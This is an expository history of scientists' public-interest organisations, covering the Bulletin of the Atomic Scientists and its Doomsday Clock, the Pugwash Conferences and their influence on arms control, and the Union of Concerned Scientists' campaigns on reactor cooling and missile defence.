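At the end of 1948 the trustees concluded that educating the public about atomic energy was a long-range task, which nobody could carry out "on an emergency basis". They had already resolved to help the *Bulletin* recruit a broad board of scientists to replace them as its sponsors. The committee then did little until 1951, when it had to decide what to do with its remaining money. Einstein and Szilard wanted to give it to the Quakers, who had worked for peace across national borders for many years. In June Einstein complained that the *Bulletin* had become no more than a publication of "neutral information".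 But the two men lost the argument. At a meeting in Einstein's house in September the committee agreed to dissolve, and its assets went to the *Bulletin*.

### A magazine with a clock on its cover

The *Bulletin* had started with very little. According to an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, found $10,000 for a conference on atomic weapons and the new publication, including $1,000 of his own. By the end of its first year, the magazine had a circulation of about 16,000. Rabinowitch edited it until he died in 1973, and helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West.

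A magazine of signed articles has an advantage over a committee that issues joint statements, because it can keep publishing when its contributors disagree. The exception at the *Bulletin* is the Doomsday Clock, because the organisation has to agree on a single setting. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, drew the clock for the cover of the June 1947 issue and set it at seven minutes to midnight mainly because the hand looked right there. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes, and from then on the setting was based on a judgement about the world.

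Until his death, Rabinowitch decided when to move the hand. The *Bulletin*'s directors then took over, consulting the Board of Sponsors, whose members included many Nobel laureates. Since 2008 the decision has been made by a Science and Security Board of specialists in climate, biology, nuclear weapons and other technologies, which still consults the sponsors. Its members compare the danger to humanity now with the danger a year ago and over the whole period since 1947. They look at figures such as the number of warheads and the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but have no formula for converting them into minutes. The hand was furthest from midnight in 1991, at seventeen minutes.

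### The rescue of 2005 to 2008

By 2005 the *Bulletin* was close to running out of money. Kennette Benedict, who became its executive director that October, gives the fullest account of what happened next in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Mecklin, 2025). It is an interview by Mecklin, whom she had appointed editor. Both have reason to be proud of the outcome, so they are more reliable about what they did than about how much it mattered.

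Benedict came from the MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago charity where she had spent almost twenty years making grants for international security work, including some to the *Bulletin*. Victor Rabinowitch, the founding editor's son, had also worked there and now chaired the *Bulletin*'s board. He pressed her to take the job, but she hesitated until she talked to the foundation's communications staff, who envied the *Bulletin* its Clock. She had seen the Clock's appeal herself in 1998, when the foundation paid for the *Bulletin*'s first press conference, after nuclear tests by India and Pakistan.

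Soon after she arrived, before any grants had come through, Benedict realised that she might not be able to pay the staff the following month. She needed about $30,000. A former colleague at the foundation told her to ring ten friends and ask each for $3,000. He gave the first $3,000 himself. She raised roughly the full amount within a week.

The larger sums also came through people Benedict knew. Before leaving MacArthur, she had obtained a promise of support from its president. A board member who had been ambassador to Russia helped to secure a grant from NATO, and the Carnegie Corporation and the Lounsbery Foundation also gave money. Another board member helped to secure permanent free offices from the University of Chicago. One of Benedict's first appointments was a fundraiser who was good with individual donors. It took two or three years to steady the finances. Her success is hard to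 copy, because an outsider with the same plans but without her contacts might well have failed.

Benedict also thought the magazine had lost its focus, since it was covering human rights, regional conflicts and much else. She wanted to return to subjects on which scientists had something particular to offer. She proposed that the Clock should take account of climate change and other technologies as well as nuclear weapons. Some board members objected that this would dilute the *Bulletin*'s mission, and the *Chicago Tribune* made the same complaint about its message. Board members were still arguing about it when Mecklin joined in 2011.

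Benedict's answer was that the founders had always cared about more than the bomb. Rabinowitch did write that they had expected it to be only the first of many dangerous gifts from the "Pandora's box of modern science", and the magazine ran a cover story on global warming in 1978. But *American scientists as public citizens* (Wilson and Kaiser, 2015) dates the widening of the magazine's subjects to the years since the Cold War, and Mecklin recalls that nuclear weapons then looked like a concern of the past. The founders' views made the change legitimate but do not explain its timing. It still counts as broadening rather than mission drift, because the leadership chose it openly, against opposition, and kept nuclear weapons at the centre. Benedict was dropping some subjects at the same time.

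The *Bulletin* introduced the new Clock on 17 January 2007 at simultaneous events in London and Washington. The design firm Pentagram had redrawn it without charge. Stephen Hawking took part, and the astronomer Martin Rees, president of the Royal Society, hosted the London event there. The *Bulletin* moved the hand from seven to five minutes to midnight. CNN broadcast the announcement live, and Benedict gave interviews to ABC and CBS.

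In 2008 Benedict split the board in two. A governing board took charge of money and communications, while the new Science and Security Board advised on content and set the Clock. The people responsible for raising money therefore no longer set the Clock, which is a useful protection for an organisation that gets so much of its publicity from it. Benedict's own explanation is more practical: she needed a board that would attend to the finances.

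The *Bulletin* stopped printing the magazine the same year. The chair of the board, a former publisher of the *Harvard Business Review*, had told Benedict that the *Bulletin* needed to get out of "the manufacturing and shipping business". Going digital saved money and seemed likely to attract younger readers, but most of the editors were committed to print and left one by one. For about three weeks the *Bulletin* had no editor. Some older readers warned Benedict that they would leave too, and she suggested that they donate anyway. Google scanned every back issue since 1945 and put them online for free, and an academic publisher took over sales to libraries. When Mecklin arrived, the staff was so small that everyone did several jobs.

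### Money and readers in 2025 and 2026

Mecklin puts the website's audience at about 600,000 readers a month, at least fifteen times what it was when he joined, with roughly half of them outside the United States. He also says that about 50 percent of readers are under 35 and 70 percent are under 45. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* gives somewhat lower figures, 46 and 62 percent, but that is still a young audience for a magazine about nuclear weapons.

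The *Bulletin* had revenue of $3.5 million in the year to June 2025, about an eighth of what the federation took in during 2024. Individual and other donors gave 34 percent, foundations gave 19 percent, and the magazine earned 8 percent. Another 12 percent was money from earlier years that the *Bulletin* had become free to spend. Donated goods and services made up 23 percent, so the cash available was well below total revenue. No single foundation appears to be its patron, which is a considerable change from 2005.

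Rachel Bronson succeeded Benedict in 2015 and was followed by Alexandra Bell, and the *Bulletin* has continued to broaden its coverage. It now covers pandemics, laboratory accidents and "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. The biologist David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who sat on the Board of Sponsors until his death in 2025, helped to develop this work. Mecklin had wanted to cover artificial intelligence since he arrived, and in 2025 the *Bulletin* began a year-long project on it, including investigative reporting, with what he calls significant funding from the Future of Life Institute.

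One of that institute's founders, Jaan Tallinn, is also on the Board of Sponsors. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and has put much of his fortune into work on AI risk. In November 2025 he discussed AI risk with a Google vice president at the *Bulletin*'s annual fundraising event, which brought in more than $235,000. His role is very different from the one the Emergency Committee had in mind in 1948, when it wanted a board of scientists to vouch for the magazine. A founder of one of the *Bulletin*'s funders now belongs to a group that it consults about the Clock. However, the Science and Security Board makes the decision, and the AI coverage highlighted in the annual report is mostly about the political power of technology companies, which is not the institute's main concern.

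On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its members called for limits on nuclear arsenals, less burning of fossil fuels, international guidelines on AI and agreements on biological threats.

### Does the Clock measure anything?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the Clock is propaganda and tracks no objective measure of nuclear danger. He pointed out that the hand was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in 2007, when the world was much calmer and the *Bulletin* had just begun to include climate change. The *Bulletin* replies that the Clock is a metaphor and not a forecast. It compares its board to a doctor, who bases a judgement on test results and on things that are harder to count. It also says that the hand follows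 long-term trends, and that the missile crisis was over before anyone could have moved it.

The Clock can fairly be defended as a warning, but the *Bulletin* also announces new settings as "the closest ever", which only means something if readings from different years are comparable. In 1986 the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads and the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight. The world now has about 12,000, yet the hand is closer to midnight. The danger of nuclear war may still be greater today, since it depends on much more than the number of warheads, but the Clock cannot show whether it is, because the 2026 reading also covers climate, biology and AI. Nuclear war could happen in an afternoon, while climate change does its damage over decades, and a single reading cannot show that the first risk has fallen while the second has risen. The board publishes its reasons with each setting,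 so a careful reader can separate the risks, but far more people see the number than read the reasons.

The *Bulletin*'s factual credibility comes more from its other work, such as the Nuclear Notebook, a column that has run since 1987 and now carries the federation's arsenal estimates. Mecklin describes the column's style as "just the facts", and its video versions get 80,000 to 100,000 views each.

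It is harder to find a decision that the Clock has changed. Benedict defends it by saying that people make fun of the Clock but pay attention to it, and the press coverage supports her. Some of the response is organised, since the *Bulletin* gives campaign groups material to use before each announcement, though the groups also benefit from this. Neither she nor the annual report names a law, treaty or official decision that followed from moving the hand. The 2026 announcement was a rough test of the Clock's influence. The *Chicago Tribune* had already used the Clock to argue for renewing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the board's own appeal reached news outlets around the world, but the treaty expired nine days after the announcement.

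The case for the *Bulletin*'s influence on public debate is stronger. Mecklin says that people at parties look blank when he describes his job, until he mentions the Doomsday Clock. Benedict, who teaches at a university, finds that young people have usually heard of climate change and have an opinion about it, but they have no idea how many nuclear weapons exist when she asks.

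## The Pugwash Conferences

Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, also helped found the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings that began in 1957. The federation, the *Bulletin* and the Emergency Committee had mainly addressed Americans, but Pugwash tried to reach both sides of the Cold War through scientists who could talk to each other and then to their own governments.

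### From a manifesto to a fishing village

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific produced a much larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, made the crew ill and killed one of them. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the conferences to the alarm that followed. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a public warning, consulting Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist who led the communist-dominated World Federation of Scientific Workers. Einstein signed it a week before he died, and Russell released it in July 1955.

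The Russell-Einstein Manifesto had eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates, though only one lived in a communist country. They warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the future of the human race in doubt and, in the manifesto's best-known line, appealed to readers to "remember your humanity and forget the rest". They asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists of every political persuasion to meet and discuss the danger.

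Joseph Rotblat did most of the organising. He was a Polish-born physicist in London and the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. Russell insisted on keeping the meeting separate from Joliot-Curie's federation, so that nobody could call it a communist event. A plan to meet in New Delhi collapsed during the Suez crisis of 1956. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met instead in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, at the lodge of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for everything.

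### How the meetings were meant to work

A small committee of British, American and Soviet scientists chose the subjects and decided whom to invite. Participants came as individuals, so they could make proposals without committing their governments and test the other side's reaction to ideas that no diplomat had yet put forward. The sessions were closed, and afterwards the committee published a general statement of findings without recording who had argued for what. Participants who advised their governments then took home the ideas that seemed promising.

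This was an early form of Track Two, or unofficial, diplomacy. In 1959, when journalists were pestering the participants, the organisers summed up their rule as "private but not secret". They sent the proceedings to everyone who had attended a conference and to heads of government, but kept them from the press. They also left plenty of time for meals and walks. Rotblat thought that holding the meetings mattered as much as the subjects discussed.

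The method depends on participants who have access to decision-makers. In the early years, Khrushchev complained that Pugwash was only talk and that the people who made the decisions, especially the Americans, were elsewhere. Rabinowitch saw the same weakness. In a 1959 letter to Rotblat, quoted in *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), he wrote that they could rouse the world's scientists without worrying about their own respectability, but that they needed the trust of the "establishments" to carry messages between governments. For private meetings he wanted fewer campaigners like Linus Pauling and more strategists and government advisers. In a survey the same year, Soviet scientists overwhelmingly preferred large open meetings that would influence public opinion, while most of the Western scientists who replied wanted small meetings on specific problems.

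Soviet participants formally attended as individuals, but they needed permission to do so, and a KGB translator accompanied them to the committee's meetings. In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash always counted as non-governmental. Christiansen and Simonen, who have both worked within Pugwash for more than a decade, concede in *Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) that the idea of science overriding national allegiance was a "convenient fiction". Official control had some benefit, because a Soviet scientist who spoke with permission gave his listeners some idea of what Moscow might accept. The Americans could speak freely, but before 1961 few of them had anyone in the White House to report to.

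### Eaton's money and the break with him

Cyrus Eaton, who had made his fortune in steel, coal and railways, offered within days of the Manifesto to pay for a conference if it met in Pugwash, his birthplace. Russell's group turned down both him and the shipowner Aristotle Onassis, who wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. The group accepted Eaton's offer only after its plan to meet in New Delhi fell through.

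Eaton soon became the conferences' patron. He paid for the first, second and fifth conferences, and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that the organisers raised for the Americans' travel to the third, in Austria in 1958. His office in Cleveland also supplied the staff that Rotblat lacked. At the second conference, his assistant, Betty Royon, and a colleague of Rotblat's processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes, and Royon's office later sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. In June 1959 the committee ran a conference near Vienna without Eaton's help. Rotblat judged it less effective than the earlier ones, probably because it lacked proper organisation, and two months later the conferences returned to Eaton's lodge.

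Eaton caused difficulty because he had his own press office and pursued his own foreign policy. On American television in May 1958 he said that the surveillance of citizens in the United States went further than Hitler's had. He visited Khrushchev in Moscow that September. In May 1960, just after wrecking a summit with Eisenhower in Paris, Khrushchev held his plane at Orly airport to greet Eaton and his wife, gave her a bouquet and chatted with them for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize that summer. He also held other gatherings at the lodge that were called Pugwash conferences, and newspapers often treated the scientists' meetings as his. His prominence put off other donors too. The Ford Foundation refused a grant early in 1960, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because Eaton seemed to be paying already.

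The Soviet members of the committee thought the Americans were making too much of this, but it was serious for the Americans. A conference was due in Moscow in 1960, during the presidential campaign, and several of them withdrew for fear of attack at home, so Rotblat had to postpone it until after the election. In September a news agency reported that the next session of Eaton's conference would be in Moscow. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither initiated the conferences nor decided their content, and that in future he could come only as a guest. The committee had already decided to correct the record by writing its own history. Rotblat wrote that history, which is the standard early account of Eaton's role, while he and his colleagues were trying to end Eaton's involvement.

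Pfeffer and Salancik's theory that an organisation heeds whoever controls something it needs seems to predict that the scientists would put up with Eaton, but the scientists also needed Washington's trust, which he was damaging. Their access improved sharply after the break. Several of Kennedy's advisers attended conferences, and the British Foreign Office, which had once suspected Pugwash of being a communist front, grew interested enough to try to influence who went and what they said. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the break, because Kennedy won the election two months later and would probably have been friendlier to Pugwash anyway.

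The financial cost is clearer. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises a study of Pugwash by the historian Paul Rubinson. In 1963 the leaders of the American group estimated they needed a budget of $50,000, about $410,000 in 2019 money. In 1964 they took in $21,000 and had $500 left at the end of the year. In October 1965 they were about $9,000 short of their coming expenses. The Ford Foundation then relented, giving about $20,000 a year at one point, and by March 1966 the group had $45,000 in hand. Rotblat's central office in London survived on what he called a "shoestring". The annual conference had more secure funding from the 1960s because the host country's science academy usually paid for it, though in communist countries that meant relying on an arm of the state.

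Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, finds it striking that an organisation that cost so little may have affected agreements between superpowers. He adds that he has not examined a detailed case for its influence, and that such inexpensive opportunities for impact are probably rarer now that philanthropy has more money.

### Testing the claims of influence

Christiansen and Simonen write that Pugwash helped lay the groundwork for seven arms control agreements between 1963 and 1993. Kraft and colleagues write more cautiously that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. They note that many of the relevant papers are still classified and that informal work is hard to trace.

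**The 1963 test ban.** The postponed Moscow conference took place a few weeks after Kennedy's election. Two of the American participants, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, were about to become his advisers, and Sachse credits them with the first contact between the future administration and the Soviet government. Wiesner got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts in the Geneva talks on verification. Sachse argues that such contacts kept work towards a test ban going through the crises over Berlin and Cuba and contributed to the treaty of August 1963.

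The test-ban idea easiest to trace to Pugwash was the use of sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground tests without foreign inspectors living on site. American and Soviet participants jointly suggested it at the London conference of September 1962, and Khrushchev offered to accept three stations that December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow as well. The treaty they signed banned tests everywhere except underground, so it did not cover the tests the stations were meant to detect.

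Rubinson goes further and argues that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of deterrence and so made a complete ban unattainable. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, was another unofficial channel and discussed the test ban with Khrushchev in person. Pugwash probably helped, but it was one of several influences on Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had just come through the Cuban missile crisis and had their own reasons to want a treaty.

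**The 1972 missile defence treaty.** At the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. The best Soviet testimony that such talks had influence still comes from Millionshchikov, who had helped to organise some of them. Kraft and colleagues also cite the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who gives Pugwash a role in preparing the treaty and whose book they regard as the seminal one on the subject.

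The timing raises a doubt, because in June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin flatly rejected the argument when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put it to him at a summit in New Jersey. Either the scientists' case took several more years to reach the Soviet leaders, or the leaders changed their minds for other reasons, such as the cost of their own system and the American decision to build one. The delay would also fit Stone's suspicion that the Soviet scientists were only waiting until it was safe to agree. Some of the same people were also meeting in the smaller American-Soviet study group that had paid for Stone's first paper, so the evidence supports a claim for scientists' informal talks in general better than one for Pugwash in particular.

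In June 1967 Rotblat and eight scientists from France, the United States and the Soviet Union met in Paris and drew up a proposal to stop the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two Frenchmen with a personal link to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, took it to Hanoi. They reported to Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, and messages passed between Washington and Hanoi under the code name Pennsylvania.

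The evidence comes from McNamara, who was in a position to know. According to Christiansen and Simonen, he credited these contacts with laying the ground for President Johnson's offer in San Antonio that September to stop the bombing if productive talks would follow, and he regarded the offer as the foundation of the later negotiations in Paris. He also became a regular at Pugwash meetings, so his account is a sympathetic one. Hanoi rejected the offer at the time, and talks began only in May 1968, after the Tet Offensive and a partial halt to the bombing. The contacts cannot be shown to have shortened the war, but they seem to have shaped the terms of a presidential offer, and of the four claims this one has the fewest steps between the meeting and the decision.

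**Gorbachev's advisers.** Rubinson's review suggests that Pugwash may have had its greatest influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, including his advisers Georgii Arbatov and Evgeny Velikhov, had been crucial in forming his views on nuclear weapons. Christiansen and Simonen also report second-hand, through a former executive director of Pugwash, that Gorbachev said four or five of the main architects of perestroika had attended Pugwash meetings.

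Shevardnadze's tribute to the Manifesto points the same way, although a statesman talking to an elderly campaigner has every reason to be generous. Neither man's testimony settles whether the meetings changed anybody's mind. The Soviet authorities decided who could attend, so they may have sent people who were already rising and already open to the West. Velikhov did his best-documented work with American scientists through von Hippel and the federation. Wittner credits the antinuclear movement as a whole with influencing Gorbachev, and Pugwash was a small part of that movement.

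### Fifteen years and then decline?

Frank Barnaby, a British physicist who had been Pugwash's executive secretary in the late 1960s, wrote on its thirtieth anniversary in 1987 that it had begun to fade away. In *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30*, he wrote that most international institutions serve their original purpose well for 10 to 15 years, then decline but linger on, and that the most successful linger longest. He thought Pugwash's failure to attract young scientists would prove fatal.

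The rule is difficult to refute, since one can always say that a surviving organisation is lingering. It still fits Pugwash fairly well, as three of the four main claims of influence fall within the fifteen years from the first conference to 1972. The exception is the claim that Pugwash influenced Gorbachev. Five months after Barnaby's article appeared, Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles.

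Pugwash's loss of influence may have been due to changes in official diplomacy rather than to its age. The United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks on strategic weapons in 1969, and once officials were meeting regularly, an unofficial channel was less useful. When relations soured in the early 1980s, scientists' contacts became useful again. If that is right, a body like Pugwash is most valuable when official diplomacy is going badly, and it could be worth keeping alive through a decade when it has little to do.

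Barnaby's criticism of recruitment was better founded. He called Pugwash elitist and noted that only about 1,000 of the world's 2.5 million research scientists had ever been to a conference. But the small invitation list was part of the method. Anyone choosing participants for their access to ministers will mostly choose senior people, who retire or die within a decade or two. A student Pugwash had existed in the United States since 1979, and similar groups formed in other countries, but they could not supply people with that access. The student groups have also needed outside help. In The Trebuchet's *Nuclear Concerns & Disarmament*, the founding director of the Institute for Global Leadership, an American university programme, describes an effort concerning international student and youth Pugwash that he began in 2016 and was still pursuing six years later.

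Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the part that nuclear weapons play in international politics. Rotblat, who had organised the first conference, was 87 when he collected it. The prize added to Pugwash's reputation among experts, but it rewarded work that went back to the 1950s and is little evidence against Barnaby's view.

### After the founders

Leadership passed to a new generation in 2002, when Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, an Italian physicist, became secretary general. The role comes with wide freedom to set the agenda, and he turned Pugwash towards conflicts in regions where nuclear weapons were present or might spread. Over the next twenty years it held meetings on Iran, Israel and Palestine, Syria, Kashmir and Afghanistan.

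Some governments took these meetings seriously, or at least did not want to miss them. The physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy, a critic of Pakistan's nuclear establishment, told Christiansen and Simonen that the head of his country's Atomic Energy Commission had once asked him to attend Pugwash. The official assured him it was "pretty harmless" and explained that the Indians were already represented.

Many longtime members disliked the new direction. They saw Pugwash as a forum for European security and East-West arms control, and felt that these had become lower priorities. The *Bulletin*'s board members made a similar complaint about climate change at about the same time. Pugwash had discussed development and regional wars since the 1960s, and its presidents kept working for disarmament and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new direction counts as a broadening of its work. The work on Iran and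 Kashmir is directly linked to the problem Pugwash was founded to address, but the link is weaker for Afghanistan.

Christiansen and Simonen, both insiders, admit to their credit that whether the regional meetings had any effect is "quite subjective". The record after 2002 shows plenty of access but no agreement comparable to those of the Cold War.

They began their book after a meeting in Italy in 2022, where they noticed that Cotta-Ramusino and the veterans around him were getting old and that hardly anyone had written down what these people had done. They interviewed 36 people to reconstruct the story. Cotta-Ramusino had kept up his contacts by telephone, text message and email, and few of these exchanges reached the archive. The episode shows how fragile succession can be in Track Two work, where the main asset is a set of personal relationships that one person may hold almost alone.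 The archive does contain funding proposals and reports to donors, which suggest that Pugwash was still raising its money grant by grant.

The Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg has since succeeded him as secretary general. Her July 2026 article, *Remember Your Humanity* (Hallberg, 2026), takes its title from the Manifesto. Pugwash held its November 2025 conference in Hiroshima, eighty years after the bombing. In June 2026 it ran a workshop in Stockholm with its Finnish group and a disarmament project at SOAS University of London. It published the papers that November as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (Pugwash, 2026), a subject that would have been familiar to the 22 scientists of 1957. On its website Pugwash lists four programmes, covering nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional security, and science and security. Artificial intelligence has no programme of its own, though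 it would fit naturally under science and security.

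## The Union of Concerned Scientists

Pugwash depended on governments willing to listen in private. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, has mostly worked in public, disputing officials' evidence in hearings, reports and lawsuits. It has grown larger than the other scientists' groups of the nuclear era and now spends about $50 million a year.

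### A faculty statement and a federation chapter

Late in 1968 a group of MIT students called for a research strike. Kurt Gottfried, a physicist visiting from Cornell, rewrote their statement so that senior professors might sign it, and showed it to two of them, Herman Feshbach and Francis Low. EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded* quotes his explanation that the statement "struck a chord" because the Vietnam War was at its height, President Johnson had decided to build a missile defence, and Nixon had just won the election. Fifty senior professors signed first, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) begins by calling the misuse of scientific knowledge "a major threat to the existence of mankind", and urges that research turn from military technology to environmental and social problems.

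The students and the new faculty group planned a day of meetings for 4 March 1969 and asked people to stop research during the meetings. Some professors outside the group issued a *Public Statement* that endorsed the purpose of the meetings but treated the stoppage as a separate matter.

In the other account of its origin, the union was the Boston chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, and the chapter was already using the union's name when Jeremy Stone abolished the federation's chapters. The two accounts are compatible. MIT Press' *March 4* dates the founding to soon after the protest, but the outside professors' statement names the union as the organiser, so the MIT group had its name before the protest. Most probably the MIT group came first, took over the federation's Boston chapter within a year or so, and became fully independent when the chapters ended. The union's own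 history mentions only MIT, which is reasonable because its founders and programme came from there.

### The reactor cooling hearings

In its first report, in April 1969, the union attacked Nixon's plan for missile defence, but it became known for its work on nuclear power. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system would have to flood the core before the fuel melted. Engineers had once trusted the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even after a meltdown. By 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted that containment might fail in the much larger reactors that utilities were ordering. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which had been tested very little.

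In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the model, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor safety, the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. But the result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how a real reactor would behave. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that allowed the metal cladding around the fuel to reach 2,300°F in an accident.

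The union was then taking part in the licensing case over the Pilgrim plant near Plymouth, Massachusetts. In July it published a report in which it warned that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail", and called for a halt to new operating licences and an independent assessment of the plants already running. In October it criticised the interim rules, arguing that the temperature limit was too high, the computer programs behind the rules were inadequate, and the rules were based on the assumption that the core would keep its shape.

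*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an NRC-sponsored history, finds no new information about emergency cooling in the July report. But the union explained the problem in terms that reporters could follow, and the television networks covered it. Some of the government's own scientists privately had similar doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the commission that his staff were not sure its temperature limit would stop the cladding from becoming brittle. In December a licensing board announced that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to license the Indian Point II plant in New York.

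The commission did not want the same argument over every plant, so it opened a national hearing in January 1972. About sixty citizens' groups and individuals took part as a single body, and the union handled their technical work. The other main participants were four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and the commission's staff. According to the Federal Register (1974), the hearing lasted 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Daniel Ford, the union's executive director, and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, reviewed the record for the union in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974). They called the hearing the first at which the public could investigate the commission's safety policy and how it had been made.

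The hearing made the experts' disagreements public. The commission played these down in a passage quoted by the D.C. Circuit (1975), describing opinions that ranged from people who thought even the interim rules too strict to "those few who have reservations about some aspect". Yet at the end of the hearing the commissioners conceded that it might be impossible to calculate all the stresses on the fuel in such an accident. They decided the best protection was to keep the cladding ductile, so it would not shatter when cold water hit it. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the new limits mainly to experiments by Hobson, an Oak Ridge researcher. He oxidised cladding tubes in hot steam, plunged them into water, then cut them into rings and crushed the rings to see how brittle they were.

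The final rule, published in January 1974, lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. It also limited oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness and required operators to allow for fuel rods that swelled or burst. Some reactors might have to operate under restrictions. The union did not get the halt to licensing it wanted, and the evidence for the new limits came from a government laboratory. But the union had argued that the old temperature limit was too high, and without its campaign there might have been no public hearing to bring out that evidence. The rule is one of the clearer cases of influence by a scientist-led advocacy organisation.

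In 1975 the Federation of American Scientists quoted a review which found that many reactor designers, perhaps most, considered the rule excessively conservative. Hache and Chung, drawing on decades of later experiments, find that the limits left a wide safety margin for cladding that was free to move, and an adequate but much smaller one for cladding held rigidly in place. They think the commissioners were right to be cautious, because fuel rods in a real core are partly held in place.

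Walker blames the commission for most of the damage to its own credibility, because it hid the tests and then rushed out rules to calm the public. He thinks the debate obscured how unlikely such an accident was, and writes that the open questions about cooling eventually turned out to be resolvable. On that view, the union was right that the evidence was inadequate, but it went beyond what anyone knew when it said "likely to fail".

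The affair greatly raised the union's standing. A scientist who had spent seven years at the Idaho laboratory resigned to work for it, explaining in an *AEC Letter* to the commission's head that employees could not speak freely about reactor safety. Ford is listed as a witness at a hearing (U.S. Congress, 1975) where the chairman of the new NRC testified. The regulators never regarded the union as neutral. In *The NRC Doesn't Cut Corners on Safety*, the agency's reply to a 1987 book by the union, Denton called the union "hardly an unbiased observer" but said that constructive criticism was welcome.

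### Star Wars and the physicists' pledge

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a missile defence programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars. The union was well placed to respond because it had recently sponsored teach-ins on nuclear war at 150 campuses. According to Shaw's *Union of Concerned Scientists*, a sympathetic encyclopedia article, the union quickly rallied scientists against the programme and published analyses of its technical and strategic faults.

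Critics argued, as scientists had in the 1960s, that the system would not work and would still provoke a Soviet build-up. The two claims are compatible because Soviet planners could not count on the system failing.

Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois went further and organised a pledge to refuse work on the programme. The pledge was separate from the union's campaign, though Gottfried was by then one of Cornell's best-known critics of the arms race. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the top 20 American departments had signed, as had most of the faculty in 120 other physics and engineering departments, according to Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*.

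Despite these remarkable numbers, there is little sign that the refusals slowed the programme. Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist sympathetic to the physicists, reports the signatures but mentions no effect on the work. Weapons laboratories and defence companies could do most of it without university physicists. Many signers would never have applied for the money, and other researchers could take the grants that signers turned down. The pledge was more useful as a survey of expert opinion. It made it hard for supporters to say that only a few well-known dissenters thought the programme unworkable, and a signature meant more than a poll response because signers risked losing grants.

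The union kept working on missile defence after the Cold War. Its 2000 report *Countermeasures* described simple ways for an attacker to defeat the planned system. President Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor after interceptors had failed in tests, and George W. Bush went ahead with it. Shaw overstates the report's influence in saying that it convinced Clinton not to deploy the system.

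### From missiles to ballots

By its twentieth anniversary the union was turning to global warming. Klinger reported in *UCS Marks 20 Years As Advocate For The Wise Use Of Technology* that other activists accused it of having a short attention span and following whatever was "hot", but envied its political clout. In 1990 the union published an appeal on global warming by 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences. Two years later some 1,700 scientists, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences, signed a *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* that Kendall had written. The union began work on cleaner vehicles in 1991 and on farming and genetically modified crops in 1993.

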